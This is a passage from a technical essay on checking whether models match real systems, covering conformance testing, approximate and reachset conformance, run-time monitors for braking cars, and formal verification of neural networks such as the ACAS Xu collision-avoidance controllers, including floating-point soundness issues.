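Here "out(i after σ)" is the set of outputs that i might produce next after the events in σ. Silence counts as an output, and σ may include earlier silences. (The 1996 paper defines a similar relation, ioconf, in which the tester can observe silence only at the end of a trace.) The theory assumes that the device never refuses an input.

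Suppose the specification requires the computer to respond to the signal "obstacle" with either "brake" or "brake and sound the horn". A computer that always sends "brake" conforms, but one that sometimes sends nothing does not, because silence isn't a permitted output. If the specification doesn't cover a second "obstacle" signal, the computer may respond to it in any way.

A test suite is *sound* if every device that fails it violates the specification, and *complete* if it is also sound and every device that passes it conforms. Tretmans gives an algorithm that generates sound tests, but notes that in almost all practical cases a complete suite would be infinitely large. A braking computer might work for 10,000 signals and then fail because a counter overflows, and a test that stopped at 10,000 signals would miss this. A device that behaves unpredictably might also pass the same test a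 thousand times and fail it the next time.

Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, show that a finite test suite can be complete under further assumptions about the specification and the possible faulty implementations. A failed test can therefore refute conformance, but passing every test proves it only under assumptions that the tests can't establish.

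### Relations with a tolerance

ioco requires each output to be one that the specification lists. That works for the message "brake", but if the output is a position in metres, the smallest error counts as a failure. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed simulation and bisimulation so that the observations of two systems only have to start close and stay close. *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) gives the definition in a convenient form. Let H₁ and H₂ give what one observes in each state, let d measure the distance between observations, and let ε be the tolerance. A relation R is an *ε-approximate simulation* if, whenever x₁ R x₂:

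```
d(H₁(x₁), H₂(x₂)) ≤ ε
if  x₁ —u→ x₁′,  there is an x₂′ with  x₂ —u→ x₂′  and  x₁′ R x₂′
```

Approximate bisimulation adds the matching condition in the other direction. If ε is zero, both definitions reduce to the exact ones.

In the braking example, a second model might slow at 4.5 m/s² instead. If only position is observed, the gap between the two models grows throughout the stop and ends at 4.4 metres, so a tolerance of 4.5 metres is enough. Girard and Pappas show that if everything the first system can reach is more than ε away from the unsafe region, the second system is safe too. With an obstacle at 50 metres, the first model stops 10 metres short, which is more than 4.5, so the second also stops in time. With the obstacle at 42 metres, the margin is only 2 metres, so the result does not establish whether the second model stops in time.

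Approximate relations are not transitive at a fixed tolerance. Take three cars and a tolerance of 4 metres:

```
A stops at 40 m     B stops at 44 m     C stops at 48 m

A matches B  (4 m apart)
B matches C  (4 m apart)
A does not match C  (8 m apart)
```

*A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) makes the same point about a related notion for systems with disturbances. Girard and Pappas prove that if A matches B within ε₁ and B matches C within ε₂, then A matches C within ε₁ + ε₂. Adding a level to a chain of exact refinements, as in seL4, loses no precision. But in a chain of five approximate models, each within 1 metre of the next, the first and last are only guaranteed to match within 4 metres. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how to divide the total error they can tolerate among the links.

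The definition also compares the systems at the same instant, which is too strict when one merely lags behind. Suppose a model raises the brake pressure from 0 to 54 bar at once and the real brake does the same 0.14 seconds later. During the delay the pressures differ by 54 bar, so only a uselessly large ε would allow the match. Researchers on *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, therefore allow small errors in both time and value. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) applies this idea to testing. In outline:

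```
two signals are (τ, ε)-close if
    for every sample (t, y) of either signal
    the other has a sample (t′, y′), after the same number of
    mode switches, with  |t − t′| < τ  and  |y − y′| < ε
```

The two brake signals match to within τ = 0.15 seconds and ε = 1 bar, so any guarantee about the model must be loosened by those amounts when applied to the brake. For example, if the model reaches 50 bar within 0.3 seconds, the brake reaches at least 49 bar within 0.45 seconds.

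"Falsification" in the title means searching for inputs that make the two systems behave as differently as possible. In the paper's engine example, the only input is the driver's throttle command. Engineers had derived the simple model from the more detailed implementation for analysis, so in Turner's terms the model has no jurisdiction over the implementation.

### Models that predict a range

*Reachset conformance* puts the tolerance inside the model. Instead of one deceleration, the model might allow any constant value from 4.4 to 5.2 m/s², so it predicts that a car braking from 20 m/s will stop somewhere between 38.5 and 45.5 metres. The set of outputs that a system can have at a given time is its *reachable set*. The model conforms if its reachable sets contain those of the car:

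```
for every test case m and every time k,
    outputs of the car at k  ⊆  outputs of the model at k
```

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) credits Matthias Althoff and John Dolan with introducing reachset conformance in 2012, and Hendrik Roehm, Althoff and colleagues with formalising it in 2016. If the model's sets contain every position the car can reach, and no position in those sets is unsafe, then the car cannot reach an unsafe position.

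This relation is close to ordinary refinement, with the car as the concrete system, and it is transitive for the same reason. Each more abstract model must predict at least as large a range as the one below it, so predictions can become less precise. The relation is weaker than trace inclusion because it considers each instant separately. A car that slows at 5.2 m/s² for a second and then at 4.4 m/s² stays inside the predicted sets, although no single run of the model behaves that way. This difference doesn't matter for showing that a car avoids an obstacle, but it could matter for showing that the car obeys a limit on how abruptly the braking force changes.

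*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, but that engineers can only check it on the samples they have and cannot prove it in general. Its method starts from ordinary equations, adds uncertain terms, and computes the smallest ranges for those terms that make the model contain every measurement. The ranges must be small because a model that allowed every position would conform to all cars but could not be used to prove anything about them. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) sets up the same problem for robots that touch objects, using a model that switches between modes.

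Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car's front brake mounted on a test bench, with a rotating mass in place of the car. In each of eight tests, they first conditioned the brake with 20 stops. They then braked from the equivalent of 100 km/h with a commanded pressure of 54 bar and recorded the actual pressure and braking torque for 1.5 seconds. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the brake was dry, wet or corroded.

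A conventional model fitted to six of the tests together had more than seven times the mean-square pressure error of any model fitted to a single test, so one set of exact equations did not describe the brake well in all conditions. The reachset-conformant model built from the same six tests contained all the measurements from those tests and from the two tests the researchers held back. But each condition in those two tests had already appeared in at least one of the six, and both were dry.

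The paper also gives a statistical guarantee. For a new test, the expected probability that every measurement lies inside the predicted sets is bounded by:

```
expected coverage  ≥  1 − (parameters fitted) / (tests + 1)
```

The brake model has six fitted ranges. With six tests the bound is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests only demonstrate the procedure and that a useful guarantee needs many more. The bound also requires the new test to be *exchangeable* with the old ones (roughly, drawn from the same mix of conditions). Every test used the same pressure command, so even thousands more like them would give no guarantee about gentle braking.

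The researchers then doubled one setting in the software that controls the pressure. In the next test the pressure rose faster, and the old model did not fully contain it between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the ranges until the model also contained the new measurements. The model had stopped conforming because of a software change, even though the brake itself was the same, so evidence of conformance applies to a particular version of the whole system.

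Large systems need models that different teams can build separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each model contains the behaviour of its own part, the combined model contains the behaviour of the whole. This holds for parts connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, as long as the feedback takes at least one time step. Errors still accumulate, and joining separate models of pressure and friction gave wider predictions than a single model of the brake. The coverage bound also depends on the total number of fitted parameters across all the parts.

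### Stating how far a system may depart

Some differences between a model and a machine are more than small errors. In *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007) give the example of an abstract store that can hold any number of items and a program whose list has room for ten. When a user adds an eleventh item, the program returns "full". That is sensible engineering, but it isn't a refinement, because the abstract store now holds eleven items and the list still holds ten. They argue that this difficulty is much worse when developers move from continuous physics to a digital controller.

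Their alternative, *retrenchment*, keeps the step-by-step matching of simulation and adds two relations. The *within* relation P limits which steps the comparison covers, and the *concedes* relation C describes the permitted departures. Let G be the usual relation between abstract and concrete states. Leaving out inputs and outputs:

```
if    G(u, v)  and  P(u, v)  and the concrete system goes from v to v′
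then  the abstract system can go from u to some u′ with
          G(u′, v′)  or  C(u′, v′, u, v)
```

For the list, C would be the condition that the list was full and the program reported this. For the braking car, let G be the condition that the model and the car have the same speed. After one second, the model has slowed from 20 to 15 m/s and the car to 15.5 m/s. G no longer holds, but a concession that allows the car to be up to 0.5 m/s faster does.

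The condition then can't be applied to the next second, because it assumes that G holds at the start. In ordinary simulation each matched step leaves G true for the next, but a conceded step may not. To cover the whole stop, G itself would have to allow a difference of 0.5 m/s after one second, 1 m/s after two, and so on, so the tolerances would accumulate again.

Retrenchment is therefore better at documenting a departure than at guaranteeing safety. Someone still has to judge whether the concession is acceptable, and a concession that allowed everything would be useless. Dupont's *Correct-by-Construction Design of Hybrid Systems Based on Refinement and Proof* (2021) stays closer to refinement. It treats replacing one set of equations with an approximately equivalent set as a refinement step, and applies this to a robot and an inverted pendulum.

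### Checking the model while the car drives

Tests before a car is delivered can't cover every road. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex*, introduced in 2014, checks the model during each journey. It starts from a proven theorem about a *hybrid program*, which combines ordinary instructions for the controller with differential equations for the car's motion. Much like a Hoare triple, the theorem states that if the car starts in a safe state, every run of the program keeps it safe.

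ModelPlex then derives a *monitor*, a small program that checks whether the model could have gone from the previous sensor readings to the present ones. The rules of the proof system replace the program and its differential equations with plain arithmetic, so that whenever the arithmetic condition holds, a matching run of the model exists. For a car braking at between 4.4 and 5.2 m/s², with readings every 0.1 seconds, the condition on speed is:

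```
v − 5.2 × 0.1  ≤  v_new  ≤  v − 4.4 × 0.1

from 20 m/s:     19.48  ≤  v_new  ≤  19.56
```

The full monitor also checks the position, the time since the last reading and the controller's decision. If every pair of readings passes, the readings form a run of the model, so the safety theorem applies to them. Fetzer objected that no proof can establish that a device obeys its model. A monitor doesn't prove this either, but on every journey it collects evidence about whether the device has obeyed its model up to the latest reading.

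Suppose the car reaches ice at 20 m/s and slows at only 2 m/s². The next speed reading is 19.8 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm within a tenth of a second. But at that deceleration the car needs 100 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the alarm is correct but comes too late for the car to stop before hitting it.

The fallback action therefore matters as much as the alarm. ModelPlex can check a command before it reaches the brakes or engine and replace an unsafe one with braking, even if a neural network chose the command. This works while the road fits the model. Once the road departs from the model, a proof that braking is safe may rest on the assumption that has failed. ModelPlex can also generate a monitor that checks one step ahead and intervenes unless the car would remain safe under a stated maximum disturbance. For example, a car with 50 metres of clear road ahead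 would have to stay below about 14 m/s to allow for ice, even when the road is dry.

Sensor errors require a similar compromise. The permitted speed range above is only 0.08 m/s wide, so a slightly inaccurate sensor would cause false alarms. Widening the range prevents them but makes small departures harder to detect. The monitor is itself software and could contain mistakes. In 2018 Brandon Bohrer and colleagues addressed this with VeriPhy, a set of tools that extends the proof to the monitor's machine code. The proof still depends on the sensors and processor working correctly.

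### Learned models of the surroundings

Physics supplies equations for a brake but not for pedestrians or other drivers, so developers increasingly train models on recorded data instead. Conformance is still possible with a learned component. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues also treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network to predict its pressure. After they added uncertain terms, the network's predicted sets contained all the measurements, though the sets were wider than the physics-based model's.

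Exchangeability is harder to ensure when a system learns, because learning also changes where it goes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never encountered them. The model's past accuracy in the corridor is no evidence that it is accurate on the shortcut. Delgrange proposes estimating the model's error separately for different places, updating the estimates as the robot moves, and treating rarely visited routes as uncertified. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't report a system that does all this.

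Conformance testing also presupposes that the tester can see what happened. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that write programs for robots, and finds that the judge of a physical test is often unreliable. On FailBench, a benchmark of robots handling objects, the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling success from failure, where guessing would score 0.5. About a quarter of the failed attempts analyzed in another system, OpenRUA, involved a success condition that the instructions omitted or contradicted. A robot that such a judge passes may still have violated its specification.

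A run-time monitor on a car depends on perception in the same way. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, it reports an empty road, and every reading of speed and position still fits the model, so the monitor raises no alarm. When the software finally detects the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, the sudden change violates the model, but a car travelling at 20 m/s needs more than 38 metres to stop, even with the hardest braking the model allows.

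## The ACAS Xu networks and learned controllers

A trained neural network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove theorems about it directly, whereas they can only test whether a physical brake matches its model. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

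Verification researchers have practised longest on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored the best action for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe an early prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. The system has seven inputs:

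| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to one's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to one's own heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft |
| τ | Time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically |
| a_prev | The previous advisory |

The last two inputs select one of the 45 networks, and the other five go into that network. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

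The table could not serve as a complete specification for the networks. It covers a finite set of situations, whereas a network gives scores for every distance, angle and speed in between, and Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes outperform the table. The engineers who designed the software therefore wrote separate safety properties, according to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Here are two of them, with y for a score and the turns abbreviated to WL, WR, SL and SR:

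```
property 2
  if    ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ft  and  v_own ≥ 1,145 ft/s  and  v_int ≤ 60 ft/s
  then  y_COC < y_WL  or  y_COC < y_WR  or  y_COC < y_SL  or  y_COC < y_SR

property 3
  if    the intruder is directly ahead (θ near 0)
        and flying towards the aircraft (ψ near π)
  then  y_COC > y_WL  or  y_COC > y_WR  or  y_COC > y_SL  or  y_COC > y_SR
```

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the best option when the intruder is approaching head-on. Like a Hoare triple, each property has a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. The network f must satisfy Q(f(x)) for every input x that satisfies P.

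### Why most learned systems have no such specification

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why engineers can write properties for controllers. First, the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and distance, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of values. Second, the properties only need to exclude unsafe actions. Property 3, for example, doesn't prescribe a left or a right turn, so engineers could write it without working out the ideal response to every encounter.

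Perception networks have neither advantage, because a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself and no one knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could write one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

Researchers specify something weaker instead. The usual choice is *robustness*, which requires that small changes to an input x̂ cause only small changes in the output:

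```
for every x,   if  ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε   then  ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
```

For a classifier, the requirement is usually that the label stays the same. Robustness does little to ensure that the label is right, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. In practice, researchers choose x̂ from images that people have already labelled, so the specification is a list of small regions around known examples. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this list stands in for the set of images the network will receive in use, which nobody can define precisely.

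Another approach uses a second network to define the images. One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, joins a generator that draws a road scene with a car at a given distance to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the given distance. This does specify correct perception, but only for pictures the generator can draw, and applying the proof to a real camera requires assuming that those pictures resemble camera images.

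### Verifying a toy network

To prove property 3, a verifier has to reason about infinitely many distances and angles together. The method is easiest to follow on a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden nodes:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)          property:  y ≤ 1.5
```

This network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true. The simplest way to look for a proof is to push intervals through the network:

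```
x          lies in [−1, 1]
ReLU(x)    lies in [0, 1]
ReLU(−x)   lies in [0, 1]
y          lies in [0, 2]
```

The upper bound of 2 is greater than 1.5, so the proof fails. It has not shown that the property is false, because no x gives an output of 2. For both nodes to reach 1, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, and interval arithmetic loses the fact that the nodes share an input. Splitting the range at 0 restores enough of that information:

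```
x in [−1, 0]:    ReLU(x) = 0           ReLU(−x) in [0, 1]     y in [0, 1]
x in [0, 1]:     ReLU(x) in [0, 1]     ReLU(−x) = 0           y in [0, 1]
```

Both halves satisfy the property, and together they cover every input. In this method, called *branch and bound*, the verifier computes a bound, splits any region where the bound is too loose, and repeats until it has proved the property everywhere or found an input that violates it. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, trying x = 1 would have refuted it.

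Better bounds reduce the need to split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both nodes gives:

```
y  ≤  (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2  =  1
```

The x cancels, so this *linear bound propagation* proves the property without splitting. It works because it carries formulas in x, rather than numbers, from layer to layer. A line also bounds ReLU from below, and any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. In deep networks the slack from many nodes still adds up, so the verifier also has to split.

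### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues took a different route. Their program Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU node by two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. Their own worked example uses the same toy network, and asks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

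```
                                     x     b₁    f₁    b₂     f₂    y
start                                0     0     0     0      0     0
raise y, and f₁ to match             0     0     0.5   0      0     0.5
raise b₁, since f₁ = ReLU(b₁)        0     0.5   0.5   0      0     0.5
correct x and b₂, since b₁ = x
    and b₂ = −x                      0.5   0.5   0.5   −0.5   0     0.5
```

Every equation now holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without splitting. Reluplex splits a node into its two cases, b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, only after repairing that node five times. To prove a safety property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. The property holds if every branch of the search ends in a contradiction.

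With 300 nodes there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, and the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, since one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any logical puzzle of a certain kind, because networks can encode such puzzles. Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. Then a ReLU node can compute "a or b or c":

```
1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
```

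This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Other nodes can join many such clauses with "and", and can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can then output "true" exactly when the clauses have a solution, and no known algorithm can decide this quickly in every case. The verification competition includes 100 networks built this way, half of them from sets of clauses known to have no solution, to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

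Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues observed that after Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the nodes, the bounds often made it unnecessary to split the rest. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks, in 171 combinations of property and network. It proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. It proved property 3 on all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours in total. The first property, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" for distant, slow intruders, took more than four and a half days and 1.5 million splits.

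Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may still prefer turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The verifier worked as intended, and its results led people to reconsider the property.

### The size of network that verifiers now handle

ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). The 2026 competition still includes them, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. It also includes questions about much larger networks, up to VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 questions allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

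The design of two benchmarks shows what verifiers can do. One contains image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Its designers removed the images for which plain linear bound propagation already proved robustness, because those were too easy. For the other, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained classifiers to be robust and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about them, of which only 5 per cent timed out after 1,000 seconds. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and for 66 per cent of them the verifier proved that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For a network of the same design trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were only 57 and 35 per cent.

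A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which use the architecture behind modern language models, have only about 70,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. No result here is close to a proof about a large language model.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the previous year. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

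A *sound verifier* never declares a property true when it is false. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but this only discourages errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and could not guarantee soundness. A better remedy, similar to the small core of HOL, is to have a much simpler program check evidence for each result. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how the verifier Marabou can output this evidence. Marabou is a large program that would be close to impossible to verify, but researchers have proved a version of its checker correct in the theorem prover Imandra.

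### From the network to the aircraft

Property 3 doesn't imply that two aircraft will miss each other. A network could satisfy it and still advise a strong left turn for one second and a strong right turn for the next, which would leave the aircraft flying almost straight at the intruder. Safety depends on the sequence of advisories, how the aircraft responds and what the intruder does.

There is also software between the sensors and the network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the whole program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The function e, the *embedding*, turns real-world quantities into the network's input numbers, f is the network, u turns its output back into something meaningful, and s is the rest of the program. They divide the proof into three parts:

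```
1. The network f has property Ξ.
2. Any network with property Ξ, placed between e and u, has property Φ.
3. Any component with property Φ makes the whole program satisfy Ψ.
```

A neural network verifier proves only the first part. For ACAS Xu, Ξ would be about rescaled numbers, Φ about feet and radians, and Ψ about the aircraft. If e supplied degrees where the network expected radians, the proof of Ξ would still be valid, but the second part would fail.

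Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting these levels the *embedding gap*. Many of the network's possible inputs correspond to nothing in the world. If an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier usually considers the whole range from 0 to 1, because checking each value separately takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. It may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither "yes" nor "no". The ACAS Xu prototype avoids this problem for the previous advisory by using separate networks for each possible advisory, but the code that selects the network then needs its own proof.

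With language, the gap between the inputs verified and the sentences people write can also hide real failures. One competition benchmark tests a filter meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and had verifiers check the filter on the smallest box containing them. Most points in the box may correspond to no sentence, while a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it, where the proof does not apply.

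One way to address the third part is *closed-loop reachability*. A tool starts with a set of possible states of the vehicle, computes every action the network might choose in them, works out which states the vehicle could physically reach next, and repeats. This covers the network and its surroundings together. But Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, note that the guarantees usually cover only a limited time, and that performance falls quickly as that period grows.

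They instead prove that *any* controller with a certain property keeps the system safe forever, and leave a neural network verifier to check that the trained network has it. Their running example is a car in a crosswind. At each time step, with p for distance from the middle of the road, v for sideways velocity, w for wind and r for the sensor reading, the model is:

```
p′ = p + v + w′           the wind changes by at most 1 per step
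r′ = p′ + e′              the sensor error e′ is at most 0.25 either way
v′ = v + f(r′, r)         f is the neural network
```

The property required of the network is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

```
| f(r′, r) + 2r′ − r |  <  1.25
```

so f(r′, r) equals r − 2r′ plus some error d smaller than 1.25. To find the next position p″, one substitutes this into the model, and the old positions cancel:

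```
p″  =  p′ + v′ + w″
    =  2p′ − p + (w″ − w′) + f(r′, r)
    =  e − 2e′ + (w″ − w′) + d

|p″|  <  0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.25  =  3
```

The car stays within 3 units of the middle of the road, so the next sensor reading is within 3.25. The network's property applies in that range, and the same argument covers the following step. If the car starts suitably, it never leaves the road. The verifier only had to check a function of two numbers, and only that check needs repeating if someone retrains the network.

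Daggitt and colleagues carried out the proof in four proof assistants. Their language, Vehicle, generates both the query for the verifier and the corresponding assumption for the proof assistant from one specification, which keeps the two consistent. Earlier compositional work had joined the verifier's part of the proof to the proof assistant's part by hand. The proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer without rechecking it, so the verifier is part of the trusted base.

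Their second case is a simulated device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five measurements of a patient. The network must never choose a dose whose peak, added to the drug already in the blood, would exceed a safe limit. They proved in Rocq that if the network meets this requirement, and doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the concentration stays below the limit indefinitely. They believe this is the first such proof in a general-purpose proof assistant for a continuously changing system with a neural controller. The proof treats the body as a single volume of blood, so, as with the brake, someone must still test whether patients fit the model. Both cases are simpler than two aircraft manoeuvring around each other.

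### Whether a trained network is an implementation

In *From Coding To Curing*, Angius and Plebe (2023) argue that the language of specification and correctness misdescribes deep learning. A programmer writes instructions to meet a specification, whereas the developer of a trained model mostly selects and prepares data, which Angius and Plebe call "curing". The function the model ends up performing depends far more on the data than on the algorithms. They conclude that trained models aren't implementations under any available definition that ties an artefact's function to its makers' intentions. They say one can assess such a model's experimental validity but not its correctness.

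Property 2 gives their view some support. When 35 networks violated it, the violation was treated as a fault in the property rather than in the networks. In Raymond Turner's terms, the property turned out to have no jurisdiction over them. But engineers revise the specifications of ordinary programs too, and it is hard to imagine anyone excusing a network that advised "clear of conflict" with an aircraft approaching head-on. Property 3, which forbids this, does have jurisdiction, although it covers only a small part of what the network should do.

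A network's origin in training is also a weak reason to deny that it can be correct. Refinement compares behaviours, regardless of how the program was produced. Nobody wrote seL4's machine code by hand either, and translation validation established that it was correct without examining the compiler. A neural network verifier also ignores the training. The important difference is that the compiler started from a source program that fixed the kernel's behaviour, while training starts from examples that don't specify the output for most inputs.

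Developers can also train a network to satisfy a written property. In *property-driven training*, a program searches for inputs that violate the property and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. For the requirement that an output y be at most t, the penalty could be max(0, y − t), which is zero when the requirement holds. Flinkow and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the network was 99.3 per cent accurate but satisfied a robustness property on only 0.5 per cent of inputs chosen to break it. Property-driven training raised that share to 92.4 per cent and lowered accuracy to 97 per cent. For a gliding drone, they wanted the controller to pitch up when the drone was just above its path and diving fast. The ordinary network never did so in their tests. The network trained on the property did so on 95 per cent of the adversarial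 inputs, though it fitted its training data less closely. These are only test results, and the controller still failed on 5 per cent of those inputs, so a verifier is needed after training.

When no one can write the property, or the network is too large for a proof, statistics can still support a claim. Several tools in the competition offer guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Even without such a tool, if n randomly chosen cases all pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Earlier certification work for this family of collision-avoidance systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had passed and were a fair sample of real traffic, one could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about two in a million. That is a claim of experimental validity in Angius and Plebe's sense, and it would not exclude a rare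 encounter in which the advice is always wrong.

Their account best fits image classifiers, speech recognisers and similar systems, since people judge these by accuracy on examples and have no other complete standard. A robustness proof for such a network shows that it is correct with respect to robustness, but experiments still have to test its labels. The language of implementation suits small controllers such as the ACAS Xu networks, the crosswind car and the dosing device, whose inputs are physical quantities and whose dangerous actions engineers can list, though even there it covers only the listed properties. Simulation and flight tests have to show whether ACAS Xu gives pilots or autopilots good advice, with few needless turns.

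Many vehicles contain both kinds of network, one that estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image and another that decides how hard to brake. A proof about the braking network can assume that the estimate is within half a metre of the true distance, just as the crosswind proof assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25. The evidence for that assumption comes from testing the distance network on images.

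## One neural network on different hardware

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks and the crosswind car treat a network as a function on real numbers. The computer running it uses *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three significant decimal digits, in which the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4 but the machine stores 1250.

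Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. The usual 64-bit format has 53 binary digits of precision, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only every second whole number. On a machine that rounds downwards (towards minus infinity):

```
(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³  =  2⁵³ − 2⁵³  =  0
(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1  =  0 + 1      =  1
```

Floating-point addition is not *associative*. Each node of a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums among many small cores. How it splits them depends on the chip, the software library and the size of the job.

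Rounding can also destroy a property that holds over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU that computes x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 as x rises from 15 to 15.00000286.

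### Two verification problems

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network f from the deployed network r. The deployed network depends on an *environment* E, which includes the chip, the number format, the software and the order of operations. If the order can vary from run to run, r(x, E) is the set of all outputs that can occur. To verify that a classifier keeps its label near an image x\*, they compute how far the score of that label leads each of the others. No lead may be negative:

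```
theoretical:   for every x within ε of x*,
                   f(x) ≥ 0

deployed:      for every x within ε of x* that E can represent,
               and every z in r(x, E),
                   z ≥ 0
```

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it never wrongly declares the first statement true, and *practically sound* if it never wrongly declares the second true. Neither statement implies the other, since rounding can turn a small positive lead into a negative one or a small negative lead into zero. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound, because it then gives exact answers about f.

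Interval bounds show the difference. A careful verifier rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. For the sum above, it gets a different interval from each order:

```
(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1      [0, 0] + 1              =  [1, 1]
(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³      [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] − 2⁵³    =  [0, 2]
```

Both intervals contain the true sum, 1, so both are theoretically sound. But the first leaves out 0, which a device that adds in the other order can produce.

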